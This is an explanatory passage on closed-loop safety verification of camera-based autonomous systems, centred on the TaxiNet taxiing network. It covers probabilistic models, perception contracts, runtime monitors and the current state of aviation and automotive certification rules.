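Closed-loop verification covers the whole cycle in which a vehicle observes, steers, moves and observes again. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies this to an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. The system's network, TaxiNet, takes a 360 by 200 pixel colour image and estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and turn no more than 35 degrees away from it.

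They ran the network on 11,108 images with known positions and counted how often it confused one position with another. They did not try to verify the network. The table gives the result for heading, which they divided into three classes.

| True class | Images | Estimated as 0 | Estimated as 1 | Estimated as 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
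| 2 | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

These percentages then replace the camera and the network. At each step, the model draws an estimate at random from the row for the true heading, the controller acts on it, and the aircraft moves to a new position. The system becomes a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them, and standard software calculates the probability that the aircraft ever leaves the safe range. The method works for a network of any size, including VGG16, because the table depends only on the network's outputs.

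This result assumes that the images the camera takes in use come from the same distribution as the 11,108 images, and that each is an independent draw. When the true class is 2, the estimate is wrong 48.4 percent of the time. If these errors are independent, the probability of five wrong estimates in a row is 2.7 percent, and the controller will usually recover. But if a shadow across the taxiway causes the first error, the same shadow is in the next four frames, and the probability could be close to 48.4 percent.

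The table is also an estimate. One of its entries is zero, so that kind of error cannot occur in the model, but with only 2,101 images its true rate could be as high as 0.14 percent. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also tried calculating confidence intervals for the probability of leaving the safe range.

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) relax the assumption of a fixed distribution. TaxiNet estimated heading correctly for 91.25 percent of bright images but only 53.87 percent of dark ones. If nine images in ten were bright, a single table would show an accuracy of 87.5 percent, which understates accuracy on bright images and dangerously overstates it on dark ones. Watson and colleagues make a separate table for each condition and derive rules for bounding the probability of an error when bright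 and dark periods follow each other in any order. An expert still has to list the conditions in advance, including combinations such as rain at dusk, and collect representative images for each.

Averages can also obscure where errors happen. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) compared TaxiNet with a hypothetical perfect network and found that most of the additional failures TaxiNet caused were near the edges of the runway. An error that may be harmless at the centre line leaves the aircraft little room to recover near an edge.

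Another way to handle the camera is to model it and verify the network together with the model. Sydney Katz and colleagues at Stanford (a different Katz from the one who led Reluplex) did this for aircraft taxiing, using a trained image generator as the camera model. The taxiway benchmark in VNN-COMP is based on this approach. In the guaranteed-safe proposal's terms, the generator is part of the world model, and nobody has proved that its images resemble a real camera's.

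Most closed-loop verification avoids the problem by leaving out the camera. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's annual comparison of tools. In one of its 12 benchmarks, a car follows another that suddenly brakes, and the tools must prove that the gap stays safe for five seconds. The controller, a network with five layers of 20 neurons, receives the exact distance to the car ahead. In a camera-based car, a far larger network would estimate that distance.

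### Contracts on perception error

Engineers base a perception contract on how large an error the rest of the system can tolerate, rather than on measured errors. The contract requires the camera and network to stay within that limit.

A simplified taxiway shows the idea. Let $y$ be the aircraft's distance in metres from the centre line, positive on one side and negative on the other, and let $\hat{y}$ be the network's estimate. At each step the controller removes half of the estimated distance, so the new position is $y - \hat{y}/2$. If the estimate is never wrong by more than $e$ metres, then

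$$\left| y - \tfrac{1}{2}\hat{y} \right| \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|y| + e\right).$$

An aircraft that starts within 8 metres of the line therefore stays within 8 metres as long as $e$ is at most 8. This contract requires every estimate to meet the limit, so TaxiNet's average error of 1.185 metres, though well below 8, does not show that TaxiNet satisfies it. One error of 30 metres at the wrong moment could put the aircraft 19 metres from the line.

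Restricting the estimates to the safe range would not keep the aircraft safe. If the aircraft is at 8 metres and the network reports −8, the controller steers the wrong way and the aircraft ends up at 12 metres. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) makes the same point about TaxiNet, whose outputs always lie in the safe range. The paper's method first assumes the estimates can be arbitrarily wrong, then derives the conditions on them that keep the aircraft safe.

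Deriving a contract requires no assumption about the camera, but showing that the network satisfies it does. A proof about a perturbation set could help here by showing that the estimate stays within $e$ metres of the truth for every image in the set. A contract is also a weaker requirement than classifier robustness, because the output may vary within a limit. However, the contract has to hold for every image the camera takes, and the proof covers only the sets that someone has specified. Watson and colleagues add that if the network breaks the contract even occasionally, a contract-based argument gives no estimate of how safe the system is.

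### Monitors that run with the network

A monitor checks each image, or the network's response to it, during operation. Păsăreanu and colleagues extracted rules from TaxiNet that tend to hold when its estimate is correct. Of the 11,108 images, 82.1 percent passed this check. When an image fails, the system takes another, and after a set number of consecutive failures it stops or hands over control. If the images were independent and the limit were three, 0.6 percent of first attempts would lead to a false stop. In fog, consecutive images would tend to fail, and the aircraft would correctly stop.

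A local robustness proof could serve as an in-flight check on each image, if it were fast enough. There would be no need to generalize from a sample of images, because the verifier would prove robustness for the image that the aircraft is about to act on. At 30 frames a second, however, the verifier would have only 33 milliseconds per image. The VGG16 proofs from 2020 took about a minute at best, even for tiny line segments. The check would also pass a misclassified image if the network gave the same wrong answer for all the nearby images covered by the proof.

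Other monitors look for images unlike those in the training set. They need no specification of fog or mud, but they assume that a dangerous image will differ detectably from the training images. When that assumption is wrong, the monitor can fail, as Tesla's software did with glare and dust.

The safest design gives the network as little authority as possible. Cofer describes a demonstration in which a neural network planned how one aircraft should avoid another, while a conventional planner prepared an alternative. A separate program, the selector, predicted where each plan would lead and chose between them. The tests included a deliberately defective network. The safety case for such a system can rest mainly on the selector and the conventional planner, which are ordinary programs that engineers know how to verify. But in the demonstration, the other aircraft broadcast its position by radio.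 A selector that relied on a camera to locate obstacles would need a second source of information to detect any that the camera missed.

### What regulators accept

Aviation rules grade each component by the harm its failure could do, from level A (catastrophic) to D (minor) and E (none). *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) compares the European and American approaches. EASA, the European regulator, will at first accept no machine-learned components at levels A or B, and it accepts only networks whose training ended before installation. It asks developers for measurable limits on how performance may change on new data, evidence of stability under small changes and adverse conditions, and a demonstration that installation on the aircraft has not degraded the network. The techniques it is exploring for this include formal methods,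 monitors and automated testing.

EASA began turning its guidance into rules in November 2025. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, and that EASA planned a second one for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. The joint industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, addresses formal methods, but Bezzecchi and colleagues expected its first edition to cover only levels C and D. The committee had not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

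The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) considers applications individually and expects developers to set requirements for six characteristics of a trained network. One of these is sensitivity, meaning how much the output changes when the input changes, and a local robustness proof bounds this directly. The FAA also wants evidence about the installed system, so a proof about a different version of the network would not be enough.

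Road vehicle manufacturers that follow ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, derive safety requirements for AI components and support an assurance argument with evidence about data, testing and operation. The document supplements existing standards on faulty electronics and on hazards that arise without any fault. Manufacturers can largely choose their own verification methods.

No manufacturer appears to have announced an approved aircraft or road vehicle whose safety case relies on a robustness proof for camera images. The best-documented application in aviation is a small Collins network that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot, who can ignore the suggestion. The network is a level D component and does not take images as input. Collins and the FAA agreed on a method for showing that it complies with the rules. The evidence Collins initially submitted described the network's design,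 training data and test results.
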